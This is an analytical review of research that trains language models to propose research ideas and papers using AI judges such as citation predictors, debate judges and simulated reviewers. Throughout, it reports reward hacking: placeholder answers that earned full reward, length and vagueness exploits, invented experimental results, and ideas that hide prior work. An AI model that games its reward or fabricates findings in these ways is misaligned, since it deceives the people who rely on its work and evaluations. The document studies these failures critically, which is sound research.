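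## Research ideas trained on a judge of future citations

A rubric taken from a published paper helps grade plans for a goal somebody has already chosen. Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing is harder, and expert preferences like those in TASTE are too few and inconsistent to train a judge on. Citations are a much larger record of what other scientists found useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained one model to predict which of two papers had more citations, then used it as the judge for a second model that proposes ideas.

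### Learning from 720,000 pairs of papers

They started with 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024. Each training pair has two papers from the same subfield and about the same date, because older papers and papers in busy fields have had more chances to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. That left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

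The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and picks the one it thinks was cited more. GRPO trains it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its answers can be checked because the papers' citations are already known, even though judgments of new ideas can't be.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that two of the models got right, before and after training.

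| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-30B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1,000 pairs | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025, 904 pairs | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| ICLR review scores, 611 pairs | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention, 599 pairs | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Biology preprints, 160 pairs | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

On the main test, the trained 30-billion-parameter judge did about as well as GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% without any special training. The 2025 papers matter because a judge might simply remember an older paper's citation count. In one case, the judge's reasoning put a software library's citations at over 10,000. But on 194 pairs of papers published after the 30-billion-parameter model's release, training still raised accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4%, so memory can't explain the whole gain.

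The ICLR result is the least relevant to training, although it looks the most impressive. Its pairs come from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of each year's papers, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. Eight ideas that one policy writes for the same prompt will rarely differ that much.

### Why random guessing scores 25%

When language models compare two options, they often favour one because of its position. Tong and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a prediction as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing scores 25% (0.5 × 0.5), and a judge that always picks the first paper scores 0%. The smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% before training, so it must have been choosing mostly by position.

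This is a sensible way to test a judge, but it makes the gains hard to interpret. Whenever a judge changes its answer with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy in a single order is therefore

share right in both orders + ½ × share that changes with the order

Some of the 30-billion-parameter model's gain probably came from losing a position bias. It is unlikely that all of it did, but the scores alone can't rule that out. Before training, the model was right in both orders on 69.7% of pairs. If its answer changed with the order on all the others, its single-order accuracy was 69.7 + 30.3/2, or 84.9%. After training, its single-order accuracy was at least 82.7%, so it may not have improved. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which rose to 61.9%, the same calculation shows that at least 9 points of the gain were real learning.

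The controls have the same problem. To rule out the influence of famous names and institutions, Tong and colleagues tested the judges on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, subfield and quarter of the year. In another 245 pairs, the two papers had closely related topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the judge had only learned which authors and topics are popular. But a judge that lost a position bias would score higher on any set of pairs, so the single-order accuracies would be useful too.

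### Rewarding ideas with a tournament

The second model, the policy, receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It writes eight ideas per paper, and the trained 4-billion-parameter judge compares each idea with all the others. The reward is the share of comparisons that an idea wins:

reward = comparisons won / (number of ideas − 1)

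Judging every pair of ideas once takes 28 comparisons for eight ideas and six for four. In a group of four, A might beat B and C, B might beat C and D, C might beat D, and D might beat A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | won | won | lost | 2/3 | +1 |
| B | lost | | won | won | 2/3 | +1 |
| C | lost | lost | | won | 1/3 | −1 |
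| D | won | lost | lost | | 1/3 | −1 |

D's win over A looks like a mistake, because A beat both of the ideas that beat D. If A had won that comparison, the four rewards would be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The mistake made the ranking less clear, but training would still push towards A and away from D.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why a tournament might work better than separate scores. As a policy improves, its outputs become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time gives nearly all of them about 0.8 to 0.9. In their example, the random variation in the judge's scores was about as large as the differences between outputs. They instead compare outputs in pairs, in both orders. Because 16 outputs already make 120 pairs, they also designed a knockout tournament in which the number of comparisons grows only in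 proportion to the number of outputs.

A tournament doesn't remove the judge's noise, because the judge has to pick a winner in each of the 28 pairings even if all eight ideas are equally good.

The reward also can't show whether the policy is improving. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the ideas are. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which uses tournaments to train models on long-form writing, advises against using the reward curve to decide whether training has converged, because the opponents keep changing.

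### How much the citation data contributed

Tong and colleagues compared the trained policy's ideas with those of its base model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the winner by majority vote. As a control, the team trained a second policy the same way, but with a judge that had no citation training. Each figure below is a policy's win rate over the base model for 200 seed papers.

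| Publication date of seed papers | Citation-trained judge | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2025 | 81.5% | 73.0% |
| August to December 2025 | 83.0% | 70.5% |

A policy no better than its base model would win 50% of the time. With the earlier seed papers, training with the citation-trained judge raised the win rate 31.5 points above that, and training with the untrained judge raised it 23 points, about three-quarters as much. With the later papers, the untrained judge's gain was a little over three-fifths of the citation-trained judge's. So most of the measured improvement required no citation data, only training on an ordinary language model's answers about which idea would get more citations.

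The citation data probably helped somewhat. The gap is 8.5 points on the earlier papers, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 17, and 10.5 points on both sets together, with an interval of about 5 to 16. But the trained judge may have been a better reward partly because its answers depended less on the order of the ideas. A control judge trained only to answer consistently in both orders would show how much of the gap comes from knowledge about citations.

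The trained policy also won 54.2% of its comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, up from 30.3% for its base model. That is a good result for a much smaller model, particularly since the same three models judged the comparisons and might have favoured their own ideas.

However, language models decided all of these wins, and nobody carried out the ideas, as later projects have done. The evaluators also received the same prompt as the training judge, which asked which paper "has a higher citation count", so the policy had been trained on the exact question used in the test. Tong and colleagues point out that the three evaluators were right on 84.4% of real paper pairs, but they may be less accurate on ideas that, unlike those papers, were optimised to score well with a language model.

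### Abstracts that report imaginary results

The judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, where strong results are a good reason to expect citations. The policy writes abstracts for studies that don't exist, so it can claim any result. One abstract, about a way to make a model explore more solutions during training, says "we demonstrate" a dual improvement. Another reports fewer errors and high accuracy on a new financial benchmark. The base model also invented results, because the prompt asked for an abstract like one in a typical academic paper. But training with a judge that rewards impressive findings could teach the policy to invent more impressive ones.

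A judge that sees only the text also can't check whether an idea is new. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that such a judge can reward an idea for hiding earlier work and penalise one for citing it. In its pilot, a judge treated a citation as a sign of unoriginality. Tong and colleagues tell the policy in its prompt that it needn't cite the seed paper, so their method does nothing to discourage hiding earlier work.

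### What citations measure and miss

Citations have advantages as a label. Each one shows that a researcher found a paper relevant enough to mention, and a citation count combines the decisions of many people, most of whom had no stake in the result. The counts already exist for millions of papers. A policy can't change them, although it can learn to fool a judge trained on them.

Researchers cite papers for many reasons besides the quality of the idea. One of Tong and colleagues' test pairs matched a paper with a new benchmark and method against an overview of YOLOv11, a popular program for detecting objects in images. The 30-billion-parameter judge chose the paper with the new method. It was marked wrong because the overview had more citations, although many researchers would prefer to have come up with the new method. In another pair, the judge correctly chose Google's report on Gemini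 2.5 over a tool for extracting information from documents, and its reasoning mentioned Google's "brand power", which helps to predict citations but isn't a property of an idea.

Some important papers also go unnoticed for years. A more basic problem is that researchers seldom write papers about ideas they tried and abandoned, so a judge trained on citations gets few examples of them. A policy that proposes thousands of ideas will produce many of that kind. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a parallel approach that uses the records of academic institutions, but these also come from completed work.

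*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) more directly compared language models' judgments of ideas with later citations. A model wrote 200 ideas, half of them after searching papers from before June 2023. Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 published over the following 30 months. An idea scored highly if it closely matched a paper that was widely cited or accepted at a leading conference, and zero if it matched nothing.

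A language-model judge gave the two halves of the ideas almost the same overall rating (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10), but the ideas based on a literature search scored 2.5 times as high on Jiang's measure. Among those ideas, the judge's ratings of novelty and impact correlated negatively with the score (−0.29 and −0.22). The judge tended to rate grand, vague proposals highly, even when no later paper resembled them. Both correlations are weak, and neither was statistically significant for the other half of the ideas. Jiang's measure also favours conformity, since a brilliant idea that nobody pursued scores zero. The model that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, so that data may include some of the "future" papers.

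Jiang's result seems to conflict with the 84.4% accuracy of Tong and colleagues' evaluators. A likely reason is that real papers differ in their results and in how fashionable their topics are, which makes their citations easier to predict. Untested ideas from one model offer fewer such clues, so a judge's accuracy on published papers is a poor guide to how well it will rank such ideas.

### Scoring an idea against its research goal

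In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue that Tong and colleagues' judge is sensitive to surface cues, such as how an abstract phrases its results. To reduce this sensitivity, they had a language model extract the research goal and the idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers, leaving out the results. They divided the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more. Their judge reads a goal and an idea and predicts the class.

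The judge chose the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one class 90.6% of the time. The team used half of the papers to train the judge and the other half for the policy, so the judge had not memorised the policy's research goals. They first trained the policy to imitate real ideas, then trained it with a variant of GRPO, using groups of four ideas for each goal.

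Three OpenAI models then compared each generated idea with the one in the real paper and decided whether the generated idea was impactful. The table shows the percentage of generated ideas they accepted for 7,472 goals.

| Evaluator | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 27.3 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 19.9 |
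| Majority vote | 30.7 | 26.6 | 51.7 |

All three evaluators preferred the policy trained by reinforcement learning, and there were too many goals for the difference to be luck. But they disagreed widely about how good the ideas were. By majority vote, about half were impactful, while GPT-5.1 rejected four-fifths of them.

The judge's accuracy may also have little to do with the ideas. Each paper supplied one goal and one idea, so the data rarely, if ever, included a good and a bad idea for the same goal. The judge could have learned mainly which goals attract citations, especially since Kale and colleagues adjusted the counts for a paper's age but not for its subfield. Predicting which goals attract citations is useless under GRPO, because all four ideas in a group share a goal. Testing a judge given only the goal would show how much the idea adds to accuracy.

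Removing results from the training data did not stop the policy from inventing them either. In one example from Kale and colleagues, the trained policy's output describes a system for detecting faked faces and includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks. Kale and colleagues present this as an idea judged impactful and credit its technical detail.

### Learning one researcher's preferences

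Citations combine the choices of a whole community, and individual researchers can differ sharply from it. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which seven quantum-computing researchers chose between research proposals. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. The team also tested Tong and colleagues' judge as a starting point for predicting each person's choices. After 15 comparisons per researcher, it scored 0.644, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge, 0.667 for one that uses rubrics and 0.693 for the team's own. With only ten test pairs per researcher, these differences are too small to rank the judges reliably, but there is no sign that citation training gave Tong and colleagues' judge a special advantage.

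In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge for each researcher. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. The table shows how often each judge ranked two ideas in the same order as the PhD researchers did, on requests outside its training data.

| Source of the judge's training ratings | Agreement with PhD 1 | Agreement with PhD 2 |
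|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own judge did best, but the other researcher's judge was only 2 to 5 points behind. Most of what the judges learned was therefore common to both researchers, and the judges trained on language models' ratings missed much of it. This suggests that a couple of thousand human ratings can be more useful than any number from a language model. However, five models of very different strength wrote the ideas for each request, so a judge could do well partly by recognising the stronger models' work. That wouldn't help it rank eight ideas from a single policy.

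Before the judge scores an idea, another model rewrites it in plain language. The rewriter removes hype and unsupported certainty but must leave the scientific content alone, so persuasive wording should earn nothing. A separate quality judge marks the original idea from 0 to 4 for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

reward = preference score − quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

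Each quality penalty is (4 − mark) / 4. Suppose an idea has a preference score of 1.2 and quality marks of 4, 3, 2, 3 and 4. Its quality penalties add up to 1.0. If the idea is 2,500 characters long, 500 over the limit, it loses another 0.5, and its reward is −0.3. The faithfulness mark also penalises an idea that presents expected results as findings. Neither of the citation-based projects had such a penalty.

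The researchers then compared ideas from their own 8-billion-parameter policies with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One preferred the trained policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Random choices would favor the policies at least that often in total about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the researchers preferred the policies' ideas. They also didn't compare the policies with the untrained base model, so their choices can't show how much training helped. In that comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra chose its own trained policy in 60 of 76 pairs.

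Terra also compared the full method with versions that each lacked one part. It preferred the full method over the version without the quality judge in 69 of 76 pairs, over the version without the preference score in 51 of 76, and over the version without rewriting in 45 of 76. The benefit of rewriting is uncertain, since chance alone would give 45 or more about 7% of the time. The test may also understate the benefit, because persuasive wording that rewriting would have discouraged could have influenced Terra too. Rewriting also protects only the preference score. The quality judge still reads the original text, so a policy could learn wording that raises the quality score.

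## Research ideas trained to match a hidden published answer

A judge that rates new ideas has to predict their value, and the citation judges showed that such predictions are hard to check. Another approach takes a problem that a good paper has already solved, hides the paper from the policy, and rewards the policy for proposing the same method. The judge then only has to decide whether the policy's description of a method matches the paper's.

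Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a model this way. They argue that language models detect similarity more reliably than novelty. A judge can recognise a match from the two texts alone, whereas recognising a new idea requires knowledge of the rest of the field. The team used accepted papers from ICLR 2024 and NeurIPS 2025 and kept roughly the half with the highest review scores, so conference reviewers had already assessed their quality.

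Language models extracted a research question from each paper, with instructions to leave out any hint of the solution. The model being trained, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, wrote eight ideas for each question. The team removed papers from before this model's knowledge cutoff, so it was unlikely to have memorised the answers. The judge was given the question, the idea and the paper's abstract. It gave a score of 1 if the proposed method matched the paper's and 0 if not, ignoring differences in datasets and evaluation.

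### How placeholder text earned full reward

Salimi and colleagues read the policy's outputs during training and found several kinds of reward hacking. Some ideas were very long, some were vague, and others were highly specific but irrelevant. Length probably helped because a long idea can mention several methods, one of which may match, and vagueness probably helped because a vague idea contradicts almost nothing in the abstract.

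In the most striking exploit, the policy wrote a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." instead of an idea. It may have started by copying the template in its instructions, which had slots to fill in. While reasoning about the output, the judge filled in the missing idea itself, then compared that idea with the abstract, found a good match and gave a reward of 1.

The judge could complete a blank answer because it was a language model that wrote out its reasoning and had been given the published solution. A program that compares a number with an answer key can't do this. Without the abstract, the judge might still have invented an idea, but nothing would have led it to the published one.

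The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The reward curve alone would make the run look like a great success. As the earlier figures show, real ideas were earning almost nothing, which helps explain why the exploit spread so fast. Under GRPO, a placeholder that earned a 1 scored far above the rest of its group.

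In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on reasoning tasks. Judges with a reference answer rewarded empty responses, and leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced this. Salimi and colleagues' final judge still receives the question.

### Replacing one judge with a debate

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge. To compare the strategies, they collected 177 ideas from several training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. Seven experts decided by majority vote whether each idea matched its paper.

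Precision is the share of rewarded ideas that really match, and recall is the share of real matches that the judge rewards. The table shows averages over five runs on the same 177 ideas.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text embeddings | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Checklist of the method's elements | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| One call to a language model | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Simulated peer review of novelty | 0.90 | 0.42 |
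| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A version with a single analyst reached a precision of 0.906. In the final version, the two analysts and the evaluator are copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different instructions. The analysts break the published method into its main parts, look for these parts in the idea, and respond to each other. The evaluator reads the discussion and gives the reward. The analysts are also instructed not to write an idea themselves if they receive a placeholder.

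In one example, the paper used normalising flows, a flexible way to represent probability distributions, to estimate how much information two variables share. The policy proposed the same technique but left out the paper's theoretical guarantee and its application to experimental design. One analyst leaned towards rejecting the idea because of these omissions. The other argued that they were secondary, the first came to agree, and the evaluator gave the idea a score of 1.

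Adding roles didn't always help. The team first tried a moderator, an analyst, a critic and an evaluator. Removing the analyst lowered precision to 0.78, and removing the evaluator left recall at only 0.033.

### Why false positives matter most

The final judge's accuracy of 0.78 means it got about 39 of the 177 ideas wrong. Its precision was 1.00, so all of these errors were missed matches. Since it missed 70% of the matches, there must have been about 56 matches in total, which allows a fuller comparison with the single-call judge.

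| | One call | Two analysts and an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches rewarded, of about 56 | 27 | 17 |
| Non-matches rewarded, of about 121 | 5 | 0 |
| J | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The single-call judge has a higher J (the gap between the two acceptance rates) and should train the policy faster if errors are random. But the placeholder exploit became dominant within about five epochs, so a 4% false-positive rate on a fixed sample is weak evidence of the rate later in training. The policy can't exploit missed matches in the same way, because it gets no reward for them.

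Missed matches still reduce the number of groups the policy can learn from, because it learns nothing when all eight ideas in a group score 0. If 5% of the policy's ideas match the published method, a perfect judge would find at least one match in 34% of groups. A judge that recognises 30% of matches would find one in only 11%.

### How much a perfect score establishes

The benchmark shows that the final judge rejects the kinds of exploits the team had already collected. This is useful evidence because a debate between several language models could easily have made the same mistakes as the single judge.

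However, the perfect precision is based on only about 17 accepted ideas in each run of the final judge. Even if all 17 were correct, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be as high as 16% (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05), about the same as the 15% measured for the single-call judge. Running the judge five times shows that its verdicts are stable, but every run tested the same ideas.

Salimi and colleagues also used the same 177 ideas to choose between designs, which tends to make the chosen design look better than it is. Versions with four and six analysts had perfect precision too, so the result is unlikely to be entirely due to chance. But a version with three analysts had a precision of 0.962, or about one wrong acceptance per run.

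A fixed benchmark also can't contain exploits that a policy hasn't discovered yet. Later experiments address this with attempts to predict exploits before training. A more direct check would be to have experts label a fresh sample of the ideas that the final judge rewarded at the end of a training run.

### Expert ratings of the trained model

For the main human test, PhD students supplied 30 open research questions from their own work. Experts rated ideas from several systems from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written them. The students' questions had no hidden answer, so the test measures whether learning to match published methods also improves ideas for new problems.

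| | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Trained to imitate published ideas | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Trained with the judge, best of 10 | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| GPT Researcher, an automated research system | 2.47 | 3.17 | 2.69 |

The trained model was rated highest of the seven systems tested for novelty and effectiveness. Its feasibility rating was slightly below the untrained model's, but with 30 questions, the 0.16 difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the imitation model is uneven because that model learned from 80 papers, while reinforcement learning used 2,476.

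The trained model also had an advantage over the untrained one because it wrote ten ideas per question and chose the one it judged most novel. It did this to use about as much computing as the more complex systems. The advantage probably explains only a small part of the gain. On the ICLR test questions, a language model gave the untrained model's ideas an average novelty rating of 3.77, compared with 4.14 for the trained model when it wrote one idea and 4.28 when it chose from ten. Experts didn't rate the trained model's single ideas, so it is unknown how much choosing from ten affected their ratings.

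### Good ideas that differ from the published one

Most research problems have several good solutions, but this reward gives credit only for the published one. Any other solution scores 0, the same as nonsense. Under GRPO, if one idea in a group of eight matches, training makes the other seven less likely, however good they are.

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how hard it is to arrive at a particular published idea. A model writes multiple-choice questions about the hidden idea and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, which has access to the idea, picks the answers. An answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits, so an answer given a probability of 25% counts as 2 bits. If the first model needs K bits in total to reach the idea, its chance of reaching it without help is at least 2⁻ᴷ.

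Across 87 recent papers, mostly on deep learning, the best single model needed a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees only about a one in 10²¹ chance of matching a paper. The policy in *Debate as Reward* should do far better because it starts with the research question. Even so, failing to match a paper is very weak evidence that an idea is bad. Wen and colleagues likewise say of their own results that a model can write good ideas even if it almost never produces a particular one.

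Original ideas are less likely than conventional ones to match a published paper, so the reward favours the most predictable good solution. If the reward missed good alternatives of all kinds equally often, the misses would mostly just slow training down. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may favour ideas resembling well-known work. Their experts still rated the trained model's ideas as more novel than the untrained model's, probably because a small model's usual ideas are even more conventional than published ones. The bias would matter more for a model that could already produce ideas as good as those in the papers.

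*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) softened the reward by giving partial credit. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read summaries of two earlier papers and predict the main insight of a later paper that built on both. A judge scored the similarity between the predicted and actual insights from 1 to 10, so ideas could earn different rewards even if none fully matched. A different judge tested the results, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average ratings of two PhD students on 60 insights.

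The trained model's similarity scores were 35% higher than those of Gemini 3 Pro. Tong and colleagues' citation judge, which was not used in the training, ranked the trained model's insights above the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons. This is some evidence that learning to match papers improves quality more broadly, although the citation judge has its own weaknesses. He-Yueya and colleagues say that the published insight is only one of many that could have followed from the two papers, and partial credit still penalises ideas for being different from the published one.

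Another option is to accept a match with any of a large number of later papers. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrieved the ten later papers closest to each proposal and scored the proposal by its highest similarity to any of them. A proposal could therefore score well by anticipating a paper other than the one that supplied its research question. They used this score only for evaluation and trained their models by imitation.

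In 60 comparisons with proposals derived from real papers, experts preferred the best trained model's proposal 25 times and the real paper's 25 times, with 10 ties. But Wang and colleagues say that their score favours mainstream and incremental work, a weakness it shares with Jiang's measure. If their score were used as a reward, a policy would also have more papers it could match by accident.

### Separating advice from scoring

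Salimi and colleagues' debate makes the score harder to exploit. In DeepInnovator, Fan and colleagues instead used separate models to advise the policy and to score it, so the policy gets no reward for producing output that satisfies only the advising model.

DeepInnovator only partly separates the adviser from the scorer. The adviser's prompt also includes the real paper's idea, as an example of a typical true idea, so the adviser's comments could reveal part of the answer. Both prompts also list nearly the same warning signs, such as an overly broad scope or no discussion of practical difficulties, so advice based on them reveals to the policy what the scorer will mark down.

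Separate roles also didn't stop the policy from exploiting length. Because the reward was the improvement between drafts, very short first drafts earned more reward early in training. Later, the policy kept lengthening its drafts to earn further improvements. Fan and colleagues responded by penalising ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters. The lower limit would also penalise a bare placeholder.

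Nine experts in law, education and biotechnology, all fields outside the training data, compared the trained model's ideas with those of its untrained base model and GPT-4o. The table combines the three fields and leaves out pairs where the expert judged both ideas bad.

| Trained model preferred for | Against untrained model | Against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 32 of 40 | 24 of 41 |
| Level of detail | 29 of 36 | 14 of 35 |
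| Effectiveness | 22 of 37 | 12 of 33 |
| Feasibility | 22 of 32 | 9 of 35 |

The trained model improved on its base model in all four respects, most clearly in novelty and detail. Against GPT-4o, it had an edge only in novelty and did worst on feasibility. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't show how much separating the adviser from the scorer contributed. Training a second policy with one model in both roles would help measure that.

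## Whole papers trained on simulated peer review

AI reviewers are built to score complete papers, so an obvious idea is to train a model to write papers that they score highly. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) was an early attempt. It remains the clearest example of training on an AI reviewer's score for a whole paper, though its models are now old and weak and the work is mainly of historical interest.

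### The training loop

The judge, CycleReviewer, is an open model with 123 billion parameters that Weng and colleagues fine-tuned on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It reviews a paper as several simulated reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and then writes a summary and verdict as a senior reviewer. The reward is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

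The policy, CycleResearcher, comes in three sizes, from 12 billion to 123 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 12,696 accepted papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and other conferences. Given a list of references with their abstracts, it alternates between outlining part of a paper and writing that part.

Training on the judge's scores then repeated four steps, using reference lists from 4,152 recent machine-learning papers:

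1. The policy writes three papers from the same reference list.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The papers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, and the middle one is dropped.
4. The policy trains on the pairs, and the updated policy writes new papers for the next round.

Preference training depends only on which of two texts is better. Suppose the policy writes three papers about detecting faulty sensors, and CycleReviewer scores them 5.75, 5.25 and 4.5. Training makes the wording of the 5.75 paper more likely relative to that of the 4.5 paper. It compares average probabilities per word so that a paper's length doesn't decide the result. The size of the gap has no effect, so the pair would have counted just as much with scores of 5.3, 5.25 and 5.2.

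Weng and colleagues added a second term that keeps the absolute probability of the preferred paper high. Without this term, the policy began to repeat itself and its average score fell to 4.91, below the 5.12 it had reached with imitation alone.

### Invented results

To save time, Weng and colleagues had the policy invent its experimental results. They say so openly, and their licence forbids submitting the model's papers without disclosure.

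In the sensor example, the best paper might report 30% fewer false alarms on four datasets, and the worst paper 4% fewer on one. Nobody ran either experiment, so the reward could not depend on whether a finding was true. The policy learns from the pair which results sound better. A researcher whose method fails has to report the failure or try something else, but this policy could write that the method worked.

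Weng and colleagues also produced one paper with real experiments. CycleResearcher wrote the idea, method and experimental plan, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the code for about $20, and CycleResearcher then wrote up the results. The write-up contradicts the paper's own tables. It reports that the gap between training and validation error peaked higher in larger networks, but the table gives 4.699 for the large network and 4.736 for the small one. It also reports that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved validation accuracy, but accuracy fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. One paper is weak evidence, but preference training on invented results gave the policy no practice in interpreting real ones.

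### The simulated scores

CycleReviewer, the training judge, also supplied the main test scores.

| Papers | Average score | Accepted by CycleReviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted conference papers, by people | 5.69 | |
| Preprints, by people | 5.24 | 29.6% |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| CycleResearcher, 72 billion parameters | 5.38 | 33.6% |
| CycleResearcher, 123 billion parameters | 5.15 | 24.3% |
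| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

The smallest model scored 5.36, slightly above the human preprints. Most of that score came from imitating accepted papers, and training on the judge's scores added only 0.24 points. The comparison favours CycleResearcher, because only the people who wrote the preprints had to report what their experiments found.

The largest model did worst, possibly because the preference training cut texts off at 10,000 tokens (word fragments) for the two larger models and 18,000 for the smallest. The papers used for imitation averaged 28,000 tokens, so the larger models may have trained on little more than the opening third of each paper.

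To check whether the policy had learned to exploit CycleReviewer, Weng and colleagues trained a second reviewer on the ICLR papers they had held back. It gave the smallest model's papers an average score of 5.29. But both reviewers started from the same base model and learned from the same conference's reviews, so they probably reward many of the same features.

Two newer AI reviewers scored CycleResearcher's papers far lower. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested both reviewers on six of CycleResearcher's published papers. ScholarPeer, which uses several agents to review a paper, gave all six 1.0 out of 10, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave them an average of 2.8. The same reviewers gave 38 accepted NeurIPS papers averages of 6.2 and 5.5, respectively. Six papers are a small sample, but the gap is very large.

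### Why a low error doesn't mean a good ranking

Weng and colleagues report that CycleReviewer's error was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers. For each test paper, they picked one human reviewer at random and treated the average of the other reviewers' scores as the correct score. In the paper's table, the human reviewers were off by 1.16 points on average and CycleReviewer by 0.92, which is a reduction of about 21%, not the reported 26.89%.

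Either way, the measure favours a model that stays close to the average. In this invented example, a model gives every paper 5.5.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other reviewers | 4.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | |
| One human reviewer | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Model | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.75 |

The model's error is 40% lower than the human reviewer's, but the human reviewer orders five of the six pairs correctly, while the model can't order any of them.

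CycleReviewer is better than that. It predicted 74.2% of ICLR's decisions correctly, about as many as individual human reviewers did (75.4%). Weng and colleagues also show that its scores are spread out much like human scores. This means it doesn't give every paper the same score, but the spread would be the same if the scores were shuffled among the papers. The training relied on CycleReviewer to rank three papers that one policy wrote from the same references, and none of these tests measures how well it does that.

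*ReviewRL* (2025) later reported the same problem, finding that rewarding a reviewer only for matching human ratings led to generic reviews with little analysis. Its developers favoured training papers with very high or low ratings, partly to stop the model from giving everything a middling score.

### What human experts thought

Three experts in language processing each read 10 papers by CycleResearcher and 10 by The AI Scientist, without knowing which system had written them. For each CycleResearcher paper, the smallest model wrote 100 candidates, and the experts read the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. Choosing the best of 100 raised the average CycleReviewer score from 5.36 to 7.02.

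| | CycleReviewer's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| Accepted papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, but in human scoring they were 1.6 points below. They also scored below the average ICLR submission, which received 5.5. The human scores for accepted papers came from ICLR reviewers, who may have been more lenient than the three experts. The experts were instructed to look for flaws in the experiments.

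But the experts' strictness can't explain most of the gap between 7.02 and 4.8. The same experts scored The AI Scientist's papers only 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did, compared with 2.2 points lower for CycleResearcher's papers. The other 1.5 points most likely arose because CycleResearcher had been trained and selected on CycleReviewer's scores. Picking the highest of 100 noisy scores inflates the result even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit the reviewer.

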